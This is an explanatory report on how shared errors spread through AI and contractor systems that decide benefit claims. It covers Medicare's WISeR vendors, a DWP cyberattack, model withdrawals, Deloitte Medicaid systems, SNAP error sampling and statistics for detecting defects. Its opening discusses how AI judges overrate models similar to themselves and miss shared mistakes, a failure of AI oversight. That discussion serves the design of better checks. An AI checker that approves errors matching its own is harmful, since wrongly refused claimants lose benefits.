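Suppose one model drafts Ruth's refusal, checks the draft and, after she appeals, prepares the file for the judge. Of 5,000 wrong drafts, an independent check with a 5% error rate would miss 250. A check with the same error rate, but whose errors had a correlation of 0.5 with the drafting model's, would miss 2,625. A model that repeated its own reading exactly would miss them all. The appeal might not help much either, because a model that dismissed a scan as irrelevant when it drafted the refusal may leave the scan out of the appeal file for the same reason. The judge, though a different person from the examiner, would then start from the same mistaken selection of evidence.

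Research by Kim and colleagues supports this concern. They used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. Each judge overrated less accurate models, often more so when they came from the same company, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It also underrated more accurate models, since it couldn't give credit for right answers to questions it got wrong. A checking tool in a benefits agency could similarly approve a wrongful denial that matched its own mistake and object to a correct award.

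Excluding the model that wrote an answer from judging it still leaves a bias toward similar models. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, paired nine judges with 39 models and measured how alike their answers were. Every judge tended to give higher scores to models that resembled it.

The Colombian study offers some evidence on the other side. GPT-5.4 marked written answers that included its own, with the names removed. It marked its own answers more harshly, scoring them 0.70 points below the human experts' marks on a five-point scale, compared with an average of 0.48 points below for the other models' answers. But it had an expert's reference answer to mark against, which a tool checking a new claim would not have, and the experts had rechecked only about 21 answers per model.

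Like a second rater, the checking model should start from the original records. Otherwise, changing the vendor may achieve little. Gradient Institute recommends combining different methods, including human review, rule-based checks and models with different training. For instance, a fixed rule could compare the list of records received with the list of those the draft mentions. The rule couldn't interpret the scan, but it could show that the draft had left it out. Gradient Institute also suggests treating unanimous agreement about an unfamiliar case as a possible warning sign.

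### Six vendors in Medicare's WISeR pilot

Medicare, the US public health insurance for people who are 65 or older or have disabilities, is testing a split among vendors. In January 2026, CMS started a pilot in six states called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). It covers 13 services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, including steroid injections for back pain. Doctors can ask a private company in advance for assurance that Medicare will pay. If they don't, their claims are reviewed before payment.

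CMS assigned one company to each state: Cohere Health to Texas, Genzeon to New Jersey, Humata Health to Oklahoma, Innovaccer to Ohio, Virtix Health to Washington and Zyter to Arizona. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* says the companies use AI and machine learning to check documents against Medicare's rules. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, a clinician must review every refusal, but the aim is to automate approvals wherever possible.

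CMS plans to run the pilot until the end of 2031. National Law Review's *Is the WISeR Prior Authorization Pilot Dead or Alive?* (2026) reports that the House Appropriations Committee voted in June 2026 to bar CMS from spending federal money on it, but a committee vote does not change the law. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, has also sued, but its *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violation of the Freedom of Information Act* (2026) asks the court to order the release of records, not to stop the pilot.

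The records EFF obtained show different problems in different states. About a month before the launch, Innovaccer told CMS that its software for Ohio was incomplete and that it would approve every request automatically until the software was ready. Virtix denied more requests than it approved in the first three months, and CMS required it to submit a corrective action plan. Either problem would have affected many more people if one company had handled all six states, but the split did not give a patient in Washington another vendor to turn to.

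It is harder to say how far the vendors caused these differences. Federal and company officials estimated that 62% of requests in Texas were approved at the first attempt, according to the Washington Post, as cited in HEALTH CARE un-covered's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*. Washington state's lower rate could come from Virtix's software, its clinicians or the requests it received. The services reviewed also vary by state, because WISeR reviews skin substitutes only in states with a local coverage rule for them. A gap in approval rates would have been much easier to interpret if CMS had randomly divided each state's requests between two vendors.

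The six companies also work under shared conditions that could lead them to make similar errors. CMS named them on 6 November 2025 and began accepting requests on 5 January. The head of Humata Health calls the rollout "aggressive" in CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays*. Vendors are supposed to answer within 72 hours, but one request waited 83 days. Within three months, CMS had asked at least four of the six for information or a corrective action plan. TechTarget says CMS's concerns included delays, technical failures and poor communication with doctors.

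All six would also share an incentive to refuse requests even if they used different models, because the same formula pays each a share of the savings from its reviews. CMS says it discourages improper refusals by auditing decisions, withholding payment when a claimant wins an appeal and making vendors bear the cost of repeat requests. It can also expel a vendor that is often wrong. But EFF found that a low quality score reduces payments by only 5–10%. Leaving aside appeals and expulsion, a vendor that lost 10% would still earn more if extra refusals raised its credited savings by more than about 11%.

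The number of vendors also doesn't show how many underlying models are in use. EFF says important questions remain about the AI systems the companies use. If several of them built their products on the same language model, a flaw in that model could affect claims in more than one state, despite the separate contracts.

The first results for patients cover the six states together. HealthDay's *Reduction Seen in Services Following Launch of Prior Authorization Pilot Program* (2026) describes a study that compared those states with the rest of the country before and after the launch. In the first six months, use of the steroid injections fell by 15.0% and use of the other targeted services by 19.5%, relative to the other states. The researchers could not say whether the care patients missed was wasteful or necessary, and the combined figures don't show whether any one vendor accounted for most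 of the fall.

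## What happens when the supplier fails, changes the model or withdraws it?

Ohio's vendor in the WISeR pilot planned to approve every request until its software was ready. Most benefit schemes could not afford to do that for long, but their suppliers can fail just as suddenly. An attack can shut down a system, a company can change or withdraw a model, and other work can delay a repair for months. Any of these can affect a whole caseload at once, even if the system had judged individual claims well.

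### An attack that stopped new claims but not payments

On the evening of 26 November 2026, the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) detected an attempt to break into its systems and took many online services down as a precaution. The next day, people could not make new claims for Universal Credit, the main benefit for people on low incomes, or Personal Independence Payment, which helps with the costs of disability (Cybernews, *UK government's benefits system taken offline after cyber incident*). On 28 November, DWP confirmed that the attack was deliberate (Pylas, 2026, *U.K.'s biggest-spending government department confirms it was hit by a cyberattack*).

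DWP kept paying existing claimants. LBC's *Universal Credit system back online after cyber attack* puts its regular payments at about 2.5 million a day, worth £1.3 billion. The minister in charge said the department clears payments several days in advance, as IBTimes UK's *DWP Promises Funds Will Be 'Paid as Normal' After Cyber Attack* reports. One carer told the BBC that his money had not arrived, but nobody has established why. DWP says it has seen no sign that the attack delayed regular payments.

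The attack mattered most to people who needed the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) to do something new. In *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services*, the department promised to backdate delayed claims where appropriate and directed urgent cases to telephone lines and Jobcentres, its local offices. It said nobody would be penalised for missing an appointment or failing to report a change because of the attack. It also said it would contact self-employed people already on Universal Credit who had missed a deadline for reporting their earnings, so that it could keep paying them.

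Universal Credit's online platform returned on 2 December, but new claimants still had to prove their identity by phone or in person. LBC's *State pensions and child maintenance back online after cyber attack on DWP* reports that the state pension and child maintenance platforms were back a week after the attack.

Delays can outlast the outage. If an office normally uses 90% of its capacity, it has only 10% left to work through a backlog, so a week's missed claims take nine weeks to clear. Backdated payments eventually give claimants the right amount but don't shorten the wait.

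DWP has not blamed a supplier or a decision model. But losing an outside supplier would likewise affect new claimants and spare existing ones, as long as the agency needed the supplier only for new determinations. If the agency sent every award back through the supplier's model each month, existing claimants would be affected too.

### Eighteen days without a model

A government can also cut off a commercial language model that is working normally. Anthropic released two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026. On 12 June, US export controls required the company to keep foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, according to *Fable 5 is back* in Financial Express. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

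No benefit agency is known to have relied on Fable 5 or Mythos 5. One that did would have needed a replacement immediately. Buying the same model through several cloud companies would not have helped, because that does not protect a customer when regulators act against the model's maker, as the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia points out in InfoCom's *Οι ΗΠΑ άρουν τους περιορισμούς στα μοντέλα Fable 5 και Mythos 5* (2026).

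Retirement is easier to plan for because Anthropic promises, in *Model deprecations*, at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. Once the model is retired, requests to it fail. Anthropic emails customers who use its own service, but those who use a cloud platform have to check which dates apply to them. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned users of Make's automation software that two older models, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, were about to be retired and that any workflow still using them would fail. A customer who had just replaced Opus 4 with Fable 5 would have lost Fable 5 on 12 June and Opus 4 on 15 June.

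Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* attributes model retirements to the cost and complexity of keeping old models available to the public. The company has committed to preserving the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, but an agency could not use those archived weights to process claims.

A changed model can be harder to notice than a failed request because it may keep answering. Fable 5 came back with a stricter filter for cybersecurity requests. When the filter blocks a request, an older model answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic announced the change, which would probably make little difference to a benefits file. But suppose a supplier tightened a filter on self-harm without announcing it, and a summary tool began to leave suicidal thoughts out of its summaries of psychiatric records. Ruth's depression would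 look milder than it was, as would that of every claimant with similar notes. The agency would see no error message, and its test results would describe the tool as it was before the change.

### One contractor in at least 25 states

US states use fixed-rule computer systems to assess who qualifies for Medicaid, and most hire contractors to build or run them. KFF Health News' *A Deloitte-Run System Denied Medicaid Benefits for Michigan's Disabled*, an investigation from July 2026, found that at least 25 states had given such contracts to the consulting firm Deloitte. Those 25 had 53 million Medicaid enrollees in April 2023, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Medicaid for millions in U.S. hinges on Deloitte systems plagued by errors*. In its Michigan bid, Deloitte cited work on similar systems in 31 other states, perhaps because it counted more kinds of work. Each state has its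 own system, so these enrollees don't all depend on a single program.

The July investigation focused on people with disabilities. Marie Noon, who has a rare inflammatory disease, applied in August 2025 to a Michigan programme for disabled people who work. The state should have counted only half her earnings. Instead it refused her, saying she was not disabled and earned too much. She spent hundreds of dollars on medicines before the state reversed the decision in January. Her lawyer thinks the system failed to register her disability even though the state already had the evidence.

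Michigan's system had also put disabled people into Plan First, which covers only family planning and sexual health. A lobbyist for mental health providers complained about this to state officials in September 2024. In January 2025 the state had Deloitte change the system to consider every other kind of coverage first.

Deloitte told KFF Health News that it had found "no system anomalies causing routine denials of Medicaid for people with disabilities" and that states own the systems and set the specifications. Michigan said it knew of no widespread problem and that correcting errors was not the reason for the Plan First change. The state's account is hard to accept, because the change dealt with exactly what the lobbyist had described, and officials denied any problem until reporters showed them his email.

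The scale is much less certain, and nobody has an error rate. The group that helped Noon hears of perhaps two or three refusals a month under the programme for disabled workers. Enrolment in the Medicaid category that includes disabled people fell by 10% over roughly four years, but Michigan attributes this to several causes, including renewals after the pandemic.

### Shared code, state rules or one federal law?

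Other states have had similar trouble. Texas confirmed that it had wrongly enrolled Lilly Livingston, a young woman with Down syndrome, in a women's health programme about as limited as Plan First, but it denies that her Medicaid coverage lapsed. In Tennessee, claimants said the Deloitte-built system "does not reliably test for eligibility" in several disability categories. A federal judge ruled in 2024 that the state had broken federal law and the Constitution; Deloitte was not a defendant. Upturn's *Supplemental Evidence to our Federal Trade Commission Deloitte Complaint* also describes online portals that failed to register submitted documents, with similar problems in Texas and Colorado.

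Kenneth Smith, the Deloitte executive who leads this business, rejects the suggestion that the company might have reused faulty code. In the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Errors in Deloitte-run Medicaid systems can cost millions, take years to fix*, he says the systems are custom-built and a change request in one state "likely has absolutely nothing to do with another state". But Deloitte promised expertise "drawn from across the nation" in its Michigan bid. Both statements could be true, because engineers can repeat a design or a misunderstanding in another state without copying any code.

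States can also make the same mistake separately. Medicaid has many overlapping categories, and any programmer who checked eligibility for a narrow one before a broad one could produce the Plan First error. The 29 states that admitted wrongly renewing Medicaid by household had all misapplied the same federal regulation. The similarities that journalists and advocates have collected cannot show which explanation is right. Researchers would need to compare Deloitte's states with states that use other contractors, and preferably read the code.

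Some errors began in one state. KFF Health News reported in 2024 that a Tennessee woman lost her coverage when the state moved its records to a new system and the conversion merged her family's records with another family's. A state official said Tennessee and Deloitte had designed the conversion rules together. The official admitted "some design errors" in the system but also cited a worker's typing mistake from 2017.

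A new federal law will affect all these systems at once, whether or not they share code. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act requires millions of adults on Medicaid to prove that they work, or do something similar, for at least 80 hours a month unless they are exempt. The requirement will apply in more than 40 states, according to CBS News' *Democrats demand tougher standards for companies running Medicaid systems*. The states' deadline is 31 December 2026 (Senate Finance Committee, 2025). Most of these states plan to use their existing vendors for the checks, and Deloitte is the most common choice, according to IBTimes UK's *Medicaid Denials Hit Disabled Americans as $768 Million Deloitte Systems Fail*.

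Many of the law's restrictions don't apply to disabled people, so the systems have to identify who is disabled. If a system missed a claimant's disability, as Michigan's seems to have done with Noon, the claimant could have to provide proof of work that the law does not require. And if the federal instructions were unclear, separately written systems could all start making the same mistake in the same month.

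### The queue for repairs

Contracts cap the hours or the number of updates a state can have each year, so the state has to choose which changes come first. Deloitte estimated that 35 change requests for Georgia's system in 2023 would take more than 104,000 hours, or about 50 years of one person's work. Some of these requests were for changes to match new policies rather than repairs. Smith told reporters he knew of no case in which Deloitte had failed to find a way to do what a client needed. In Michigan, the Plan First change came four months after the lobbyist's email.

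A fault does more damage the longer it waits for repair. Suppose one causes 50 people a week to be wrongly refused, the repair needs 3,000 hours of work (about the average for Georgia's requests), and the contractor supplies 500 hours a week. If the state puts the repair first, another 300 people are wrongly refused before it is finished. If 9,000 hours of other work come first, the total is 1,200. If a new federal law then adds another 20,000 hours ahead of the repair, the total rises to 3,200.

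Deloitte fixes problems state by state, so an error that appears in several states' systems might have to wait for repair in each state's queue. If those states shared one system, a single repair would help claimants in all of them.

CBS News reports that three Democratic senators investigated Deloitte and three other contractors but could not establish whether states must pay to fix the companies' own errors. If states must pay, a contractor can earn extra money from faulty work. The companies deny having any financial incentive to remove people from Medicaid, and one of them, Conduent, said it earns less when enrolment falls.

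### What a way out costs

An agency that uses a language model can ask for a fixed version, which the supplier may not alter without the agency's agreement. This should prevent unannounced changes, but it also holds back improvements, including repairs to known faults, and the supplier can still retire the version. The agency could avoid losing the model this way by running one on its own computers, but it would have to pay for the machines and staff to maintain them, and it might have to accept a less capable model.

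Before changing versions, the agency can run the old and new ones on the same closed claims. Suppose each makes 150 errors in 3,000 yes-or-no decisions, but they share only 90 of those errors. The error rate is still 5%, but the update has corrected 60 decisions and made 60 correct ones wrong. Officials can find all 120 by reading only the files on which the versions disagree, though this will not reveal the 90 errors that both versions make.

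A test can also miss rare problems. If 3,000 randomly chosen claims show no differences, the agency can be 95% confident that the versions disagree on fewer than about one claim in 1,000. At the Social Security Administration's volume of 2.3 million disability claims a year, that could still mean different results for about 2,300 people. A random sample contains few claimants with rare combinations of conditions, so the agency would have to add their files to the test deliberately. It would need to assemble those files in advance, because 60 days is not long to find a replacement model, test it and fix any problems.

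Rights to the code and data are useful only if the agency has people who can work with them. Smith says the Medicaid systems are "not Deloitte systems" because the states own them. But Michigan's auditor found in 2010 that the contractor had not passed on the knowledge and skills the state needed to run its system alone. The original contract, worth roughly $70 million, had also grown by $50 million. Michigan says it can now manage alone, though its latest contract with Deloitte, for $197.4 million, runs until 2030. To be realistically able to replace its contractor, a state would have to employ engineers who know the code, even while the contractor does most of the work.

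A second supplier whose system is still running can cover an outage, even if its errors resemble the first one's. It helps much less if both suppliers depend on the same model maker or cloud company. The agency also has to keep the second system's rules and records up to date, and moving claims across can cause new errors, as the merged families in Tennessee show. The federal government pays 90% of the cost of developing Medicaid eligibility systems and 75% of the cost of running them. A state would therefore pay $10 million towards a $100 million replacement, provided federal officials approved the contract.

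If every system is down, officials have to decide claims by hand, and they may be out of practice. When Noon phoned Michigan for help, she said, the staff "didn't know anything about" the programme she had applied to. There may also be too few officials. If software normally decides 80% of claims and officials decide the rest, officials working 50% faster would still cover only 30% of the caseload. The agency would need to decide in advance whose claims come first, for instance those of people with no other income. It could also have officials decide a small share of routine claims by hand every month. This would slow those claims but keep staff in practice and their instructions up to date.

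## How can a shared error be noticed early?

A shared error needs to be found quickly because every new claim that meets the condition triggering it will be decided wrongly until somebody notices. There are several ways to find one. The most dependable evidence comes from a quality sample, in which reviewers re-examine determinations that the agency draws at random. Claims that officials decide by hand also help, because they show what might have happened without the software.

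### How many determinations to review

Suppose a defect affects a share s of determinations. One drawn at random is free of the defect with probability 1 − s, so a sample of n is entirely free of it with probability (1 − s)^n. That gives:

chance of at least one affected case = 1 − (1 − s)^n

A random sample of about 300 determinations has a 95% chance of including at least one affected by a defect that occurs in 1% of cases. For a defect that occurs in 0.1% of cases, the agency needs a sample of about 3,000. The size of the caseload makes almost no difference, as long as it is much larger than the sample.

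Sampling an affected case doesn't help if the reviewer overlooks the defect. If reviewers recognise only half of the affected cases they read, the share they can detect falls from 1% to 0.5%, and the number of reviews needed rises from 300 to about 600. If they recognise none, no sample is large enough. VBA's weaker checklist for automated letters came close to this, because a reviewer could have applied it to all 8,100 death claims without recording the missing findings.

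Random samples are also slow to find defects in small groups. If a defect hits 40% of a group that makes up 1% of the caseload, it affects 0.4% of all determinations. The agency would need about 750 reviews drawn from the whole caseload, but only about six drawn within the group. The table gives the number of reviews for a 95% chance of finding at least one case:

| Share of sampled determinations with the defect | Reviewers recognise every case | Reviewers recognise half |
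|---|---|---|
| 40% | 6 | 14 |
| 1% | 300 | 600 |
| 0.4% | 750 | 1,500 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 6,000 |

The saving is smaller if the agency doesn't know which group to suspect. With 100 groups of equal size, six reviews in each come to 600, not much less than the 750 needed with random sampling. Sampling by group helps most when some groups are tiny. For a group that makes up 0.1% of the caseload, the agency would need about 7,500 random reviews but still only six within the group. Nobody can list every group in advance, as the case of the Belfast families showed, but an agency can also sort claims by how the software processed them, such as by the rule that decided them, the data feed they relied on or the version of the model.

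A single affected case can easily pass for an ordinary mistake. If it takes three similar cases before anyone suspects a common cause, detecting a defect that affects 1% of determinations requires about 630 reviews rather than 300. Reviewers would also have to record causes consistently, so that somebody could see that three files reviewed by different people had failed for the same reason.

The number of people harmed before an error is discovered depends mainly on the proportion of determinations that the agency reviews. An agency that makes 2,000 determinations a week might review 50 of them. A defect affecting 1% of determinations makes 20 wrong each week, and the 300 reviews needed to detect it reliably take six weeks, by which time 120 determinations are wrong. A defect affecting 0.1% makes only two wrong each week, but the 3,000 reviews needed take 60 weeks, so the total is again 120.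 The total is about three divided by the proportion reviewed, which is 2.5% here. To halve that total, the agency would have to review twice as many determinations or concentrate its reviews in the first weeks after each change to the model.

### The food-assistance sample

The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the main US food-assistance scheme, has had a quality-control system of this kind since a 1977 law. *Understanding Risk Assessment in Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program Payment Accuracy* (Thorn, Baier and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. Every month, each state reviews a random sample of households that receive benefits. Federal staff at the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) then re-examine some of the same cases. The payment error rate is the value of overpayments plus underpayments, divided by the value of all benefits.

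SNAP reviewers collect fresh information about the household and check the amount the state authorised against it, so they have some chance of finding income or a deduction missing from the case file. This is an advantage over SSA's quality checks, which start from the file the state office assembled.

The national error rate was 10.93% in fiscal 2024, with state rates ranging from 3.28% in South Dakota to 24.66% in Alaska. USDA (2026) puts the fiscal 2025 rate at 10.62%, or $10.1 billion. These rates are not estimates of fraud. A quality-control specialist told CBS News that the errors are mostly unintentional and come from complex rules and reporting requirements (*The Trump administration says the food stamp program is rife with fraud*).

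The sample of SNAP cases a state reviews is much better for measuring its overall error rate than for detecting a new fault. According to the National Governors Association's *Key Takeaways*, states review an average of 1,000 cases a year, and some doubt that so few can represent everyone on SNAP. If the error rate were a simple share of cases, a state with a true rate of 6% would often get a result between 4.5% and 7.5% by chance, so a shared error that raised the rate by one percentage point could easily go unnoticed. The real margin differs because the rate measures money rather than cases.

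Florida had about 1.26 million households on SNAP in July 2026. In a state of that size with an average-sized sample, a defect affecting one household in 1,000 would have a 37% chance of not appearing in the sample for a year. It would take three years for the chance of it appearing to reach 95%, and by then about 45,000 monthly payments would have been wrong.

The results also arrive late. WLRN's *Florida SNAP error rates are on the rise* (2026) reports that the state's November update covered cases only up to May. The unofficial rate was 14.49% for the year to March, 14.52% to April and 14.61% to May. These are running averages, which smooth out sudden changes. If each month counted equally, the rate for May alone would be about 15.2%. However, an average state samples only about 83 cases a month, so a rise like that might be due to chance.

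The official error rate can miss a shared error because it excludes errors below a threshold, which USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)* (2025) sets at $58 for fiscal 2026. A software fault that underpaid 100,000 households by $50 a month would cost them $5 million a month without affecting the rate. Reviewers still record smaller errors, so a state could find the pattern by checking those records.

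The payment error rate also leaves out people the state wrongly refused. Federal rules in the eCFR require states to review denied, suspended and terminated cases in a separate sample, and states report those errors separately. A state could therefore lower this rate by refusing households whose income is hard to calculate, such as the self-employed, even if many of them qualified.

Financial penalties can distort how errors are measured. USDA could publish error rates for only 11 state agencies for fiscal 2015 because of problems in the states' reviews. Thorn and colleagues report that the Justice Department later settled lawsuits over quality-control results with at least eight state agencies and a consultant. The federal re-examination is therefore essential to the design, because the people who count the errors work for the agency that is penalized for them.

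### Do the new error-checkers work?

The penalties will soon be much larger. The federal government has always paid the full cost of SNAP benefits, but under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a state with an error rate of 6% or more will have to pay 5%, 10% or 15% of its benefits, in most cases from October 2027. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* cites a Brookings estimate that 35 states could have to contribute, based on their fiscal 2025 rates. However, the CBPP's *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance* notes that states with particularly high error rates get a delay of up to two years.

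Several states have responded by buying AI tools that look for errors in individual cases. Nevada spent about $1 million on one from the software company SAS and faces a possible penalty of $52 million. On those figures, the purchase makes financial sense if it raises the state's chance of avoiding the penalty by two percentage points, so a state can have good reason to buy a tool with very little evidence that it works.

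The tool scores each SNAP determination for risk, and staff examine the highest-scoring ones. SAS (2026) says they identified $130,000 in monthly overpayments in the first two months. If the $52 million penalty is 5% of Nevada's annual benefits, the state pays out about $87 million a month, and the overpayments are about 0.15% of that. A Nevada official hoped that data analysis and continuous income checks together might lower the error rate by up to two percentage points, which would require correcting more than ten times as much. These are early results, and the tool may improve. SAS does not say how many correct cases staff had to examine, and it reports no underpayments. Nevada says the tool has caused no wrongful denials or delays. West Virginia has bought the same product, so a blind spot in it could affect both states.

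Michigan's MiCARA tool combines AI with fixed rules to check cases before the state approves them. In March 2026, an official told state senators that the tool had reviewed 17,500 cases in three months. Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments* (2026) reports that it found more than $150,000 in potential errors in about 1,500 of its reviews, while Blake links that sum to all 17,500. The tool therefore found either about $100 in potential errors per case or less than $9. Michigan has not disclosed how often the tool flags correct cases. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) has asked the state for evidence that the tool works, particularly on complicated applications and those from people whose first language isn't English.

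According to the ACLU of Michigan, state officials said the tool would let them "scan every single case". That would remove the problem of small samples, but only for errors the tool can detect.

Florida's lawmakers approved $4 million for a similar project. The state's published error rates can't show the tool's effect, because they stop in May and the state signed its contract with the vendor on 11 September 2026. WLRN nonetheless says the lawmakers' effort "appears to have had the opposite effect" because error rates have risen. *Michigan spends $37.5M to lower SNAP payment error rate* (McClallen, 2026) reports that Michigan's official rate rose from 9.53% in fiscal 2024 to 9.89% in fiscal 2025. That rise doesn't show the tool's effect either, because fiscal 2025 had ended before the three months of reviews that the official described.

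There is better evidence about older tools, most of which are checklists or fixed rules. Thorn and colleagues found that 15 of the 44 agencies that answered their survey used a tool to identify risky cases, and only one had used machine learning to develop it. For three states, the researchers applied the tool's criteria to cases from the quality-control sample, where they already knew which payments were wrong. These are the results for Rhode Island, counting payment errors of any size:

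| | Payment error | No payment error |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the tool | 406 | 483 |
| Not flagged | 64 | 31 |

The tool caught 86% of the errors, and Thorn and colleagues consider it more likely to lower the error rate than the other two they tested. But it did this by flagging 90% of all cases. Choosing 90% of the cases at random would have caught about 425 errors, slightly more than the tool's 406. The error rate was also higher among the cases it passed (67%) than among those it flagged (46%). These figures may somewhat understate the tool's performance because one of its six criteria was rental income, which the public data did not list separately, so some of the unflagged cases might have been flagged in practice.

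Kansas and Missouri had the opposite problem. Their tools correctly passed 95% and 91% of error-free cases, but missed many of the cases with errors.

Only Minnesota had enough data to test whether a tool lowered a state's error rate. The researchers compared it with six states and territories that had no tool and estimated a fall of 1.37 percentage points. They warn against treating this as the tool's true effect, because they had only one state with a tool and few results from before the tool started. A simpler test required eight quarters in a row below the state's median error rate, and Minnesota had only three.

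The checking software can have shared errors too. During Rhode Island's pilot, staff discovered that the contractor had programmed the tool to report an error in every case marked "no further actions required". If they had not caught the mistake before the full launch, it could have sent many correct cases back for another review.

### Why can't a model choose all the checks?

IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that DWP, the UK's benefits department, is testing a machine learning model that helps choose Universal Credit claims for its Targeted Case Reviews. DWP says the reviews have already saved £1.7 billion by preventing incorrect payments, and that the model will help staff prioritise claims. It also says that staff will still make every decision, that the trial will follow existing equality standards, and that it will consider alternatives if the model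 performs badly.

The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group that has criticised the department's approach, says only 21% of reviews find a payment error, and it worries about the stress on everyone else reviewed. That is also a reason to choose claims better, because a more accurate model could find the same number of errors while reviewing fewer people. An agency with limited staff also has good reason to focus on the claims most likely to contain errors.

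A model can only direct staff to the kinds of error it associates with risk. Suppose a faulty update underpays 1% of claimants and the model gives all of them low risk scores. Staff could review 10,000 high-scoring claims without finding any of these underpayments, and retraining the model on those reviews wouldn't help because they would contain no examples of the fault. A random sample of 300 claims would have a 95% chance of including at least one.

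Rhode Island's figures show how misleading it could be to review only selected cases. A state that reviewed only the flagged cases would have found errors in 46% of them and might have concluded that the tool worked well. It would have missed the 67% error rate in the cases the tool passed. The researchers could see the difference only because SNAP reviewers had chosen the cases at random.

Selected checks can also make one group look riskier than another. If two groups of 10,000 claimants each have an error rate of 5%, and staff review 2,000 people in one and 500 in the other, they will find about 100 errors in the first and 25 in the second. A model trained on those totals would learn to select even more people from the first group unless it allowed for the number of reviews. The Administrative Fairness Lab says previous DWP tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people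 and claimants from outside the UK. That alone doesn't show the tools were wrong about these groups, but a random sample could help settle this by estimating each group's real error rate.

DWP keeps some of the model's criteria secret so that people can't use them to avoid detection. A random sample needs less secrecy, since knowing how it works doesn't help anyone predict whose claim will be picked. The department could let the model choose most of the claims to review and pick the rest at random. Random reviews also burden people who have done nothing wrong, so the sample should be no larger than necessary.

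Reviewers would need to look for the department's mistakes as well as the claimant's. In February 2026, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found that DWP's work on the causes of fraud and error had concentrated on claimants, although overpayments caused by official error had risen from £0.8 billion to £1 billion in a year (*DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers*). A model trained on reviews with the same emphasis would probably be poor at finding faults in DWP's own software.

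### Appeals, complaints and warnings from staff

Appeals give an agency evidence without extra reviews, but they badly distort the size of a problem. Suppose two defects each cause 500 wrongful refusals. If 30% of the people affected by the first appeal, but only 3% of those affected by the second do because most can't understand the letter, the agency will see 150 appeals about the first defect and 15 about the second. Wrongful grants hardly appear, since few people appeal against being paid too much. VA's count of evidence-gathering errors has the same bias.

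An appeal can correct one case without exposing the cause. Michigan reversed Marie Noon's Medicaid refusal, for example, but said it knew of no widespread problem. Recording which rule or document led to each successful appeal would help reveal shared causes. Ten reversals involving the same rule in a month are strong evidence of a fault, but a month without any is very weak evidence that the rule is sound.

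Complaints can arrive sooner than appeals, because people don't have to wait for a formal decision or find legal grounds. Advocates may also see several similar cases before the agency does. In Michigan, a lobbyist wrote to officials about disabled people in the family-planning programme. But claimants can't complain about a missing medical record if they don't know it is missing, and they may not notice a small underpayment.

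Staff can see patterns across many claimants and often know what a correct file looks like. They can't report problems in claims that the software decides without them, and managers may dismiss their warnings, as VBA did in 2020 when an analyst criticised its automated letters. Shared errors can last just as long without a model. The Public Accounts Committee found that flawed guidance had led DWP to wrongly record 26,000 carers as overpaid, and that the problem persisted because nobody led a concerted department-wide effort to deal with it.

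### Sudden changes in the grant rate

An agency can check every day what share of claims it is granting, without reopening any files. Suppose it decides 10,000 claims a month and normally grants 40%. The monthly rate would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about half a percentage point, so a fall of 1.5 points would deserve investigation.

Small groups again need separate checks. If a defect causes 40% of claims in a group of 100 to be refused, whatever their merits, the grant rate in that group falls from 40% to 24%, a drop of more than three standard deviations. But the defect adds only 16 refusals among the 10,000 claims and lowers the overall grant rate by 0.16 points, which nobody would notice.

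A grant rate can change for legitimate reasons. The number of Floridians on SNAP fell by 22% in the year to July 2026, while new federal rules were changing who could qualify, and the total can't show whether eligible people were among those who left. The rate can also stay steady while errors grow, if wrongful grants and wrongful denials cancel out. If the fault has been there since the model's first day, the agency will see no sudden change unless it compares the results with those from before the launch.

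### Deciding some claims without the model

A comparison group can expose a fault that has existed since the model was launched. The agency chooses some claims at random, has officials decide them without the model, and compares the results with the rest of the caseload. Random selection makes the two sets of claims alike apart from chance. Minnesota's comparison with six other states and territories did not use random selection, so anything else that changed in one place could have affected the result.

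If the usual grant rate is 40% and the rest of the caseload is very large, a comparison group of about 2,100 claims has an 80% chance of revealing a difference of three percentage points in the grant rate. Detecting a one-point difference with the same probability would take about 19,000 claims. Comparison groups are good at finding broad problems, even ones that no reviewer knows to look for, but they will miss rare defects unless the agency uses very large samples or concentrates the sampling on particular groups.

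A difference between the officials' decisions and the model's doesn't show which are right. Officials may refuse too many people, and the model may be correcting them. To find out, reviewers have to check files from both sets against the law and, if possible, against fresh evidence. The comparison also won't expose errors that both sets share, as can happen when officials and the model use the same faulty travel data or a file missing the same hospital record.

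It is more efficient to have the model and an official decide the same randomly chosen claims, without showing the official the model's output. If a defect changes 1% of the model's determinations, 1,000 such claims will contain about ten examples. Even if officials make independent mistakes on 5% of the claims, the agency will have only about 60 disagreements to review. It can issue the official's decision in the meantime, although the claimant may wait longer for it than for the model's.

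## How can the damage be limited before the error is found?

Even an agency that reviews a good sample of its decisions needs time to find a defect, confirm it and stop the model. Until then, the number of people harmed depends on how many claims the model decides and what happens to people whose claims it decides wrongly.

### How many people one defect reaches

If reviewers re-examine a random fraction f of the model's determinations, the model will have made on average about 1/f defective ones by the time the first enters the sample. With a 2% sample, that is 50. A faster rollout doesn't change this number, because defective determinations also enter the sample proportionally faster.

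More follow while the file waits for a reviewer, the reviewer works out what went wrong and somebody decides to stop the model. The average total is:

exposure = 1/f + v × m × d × t

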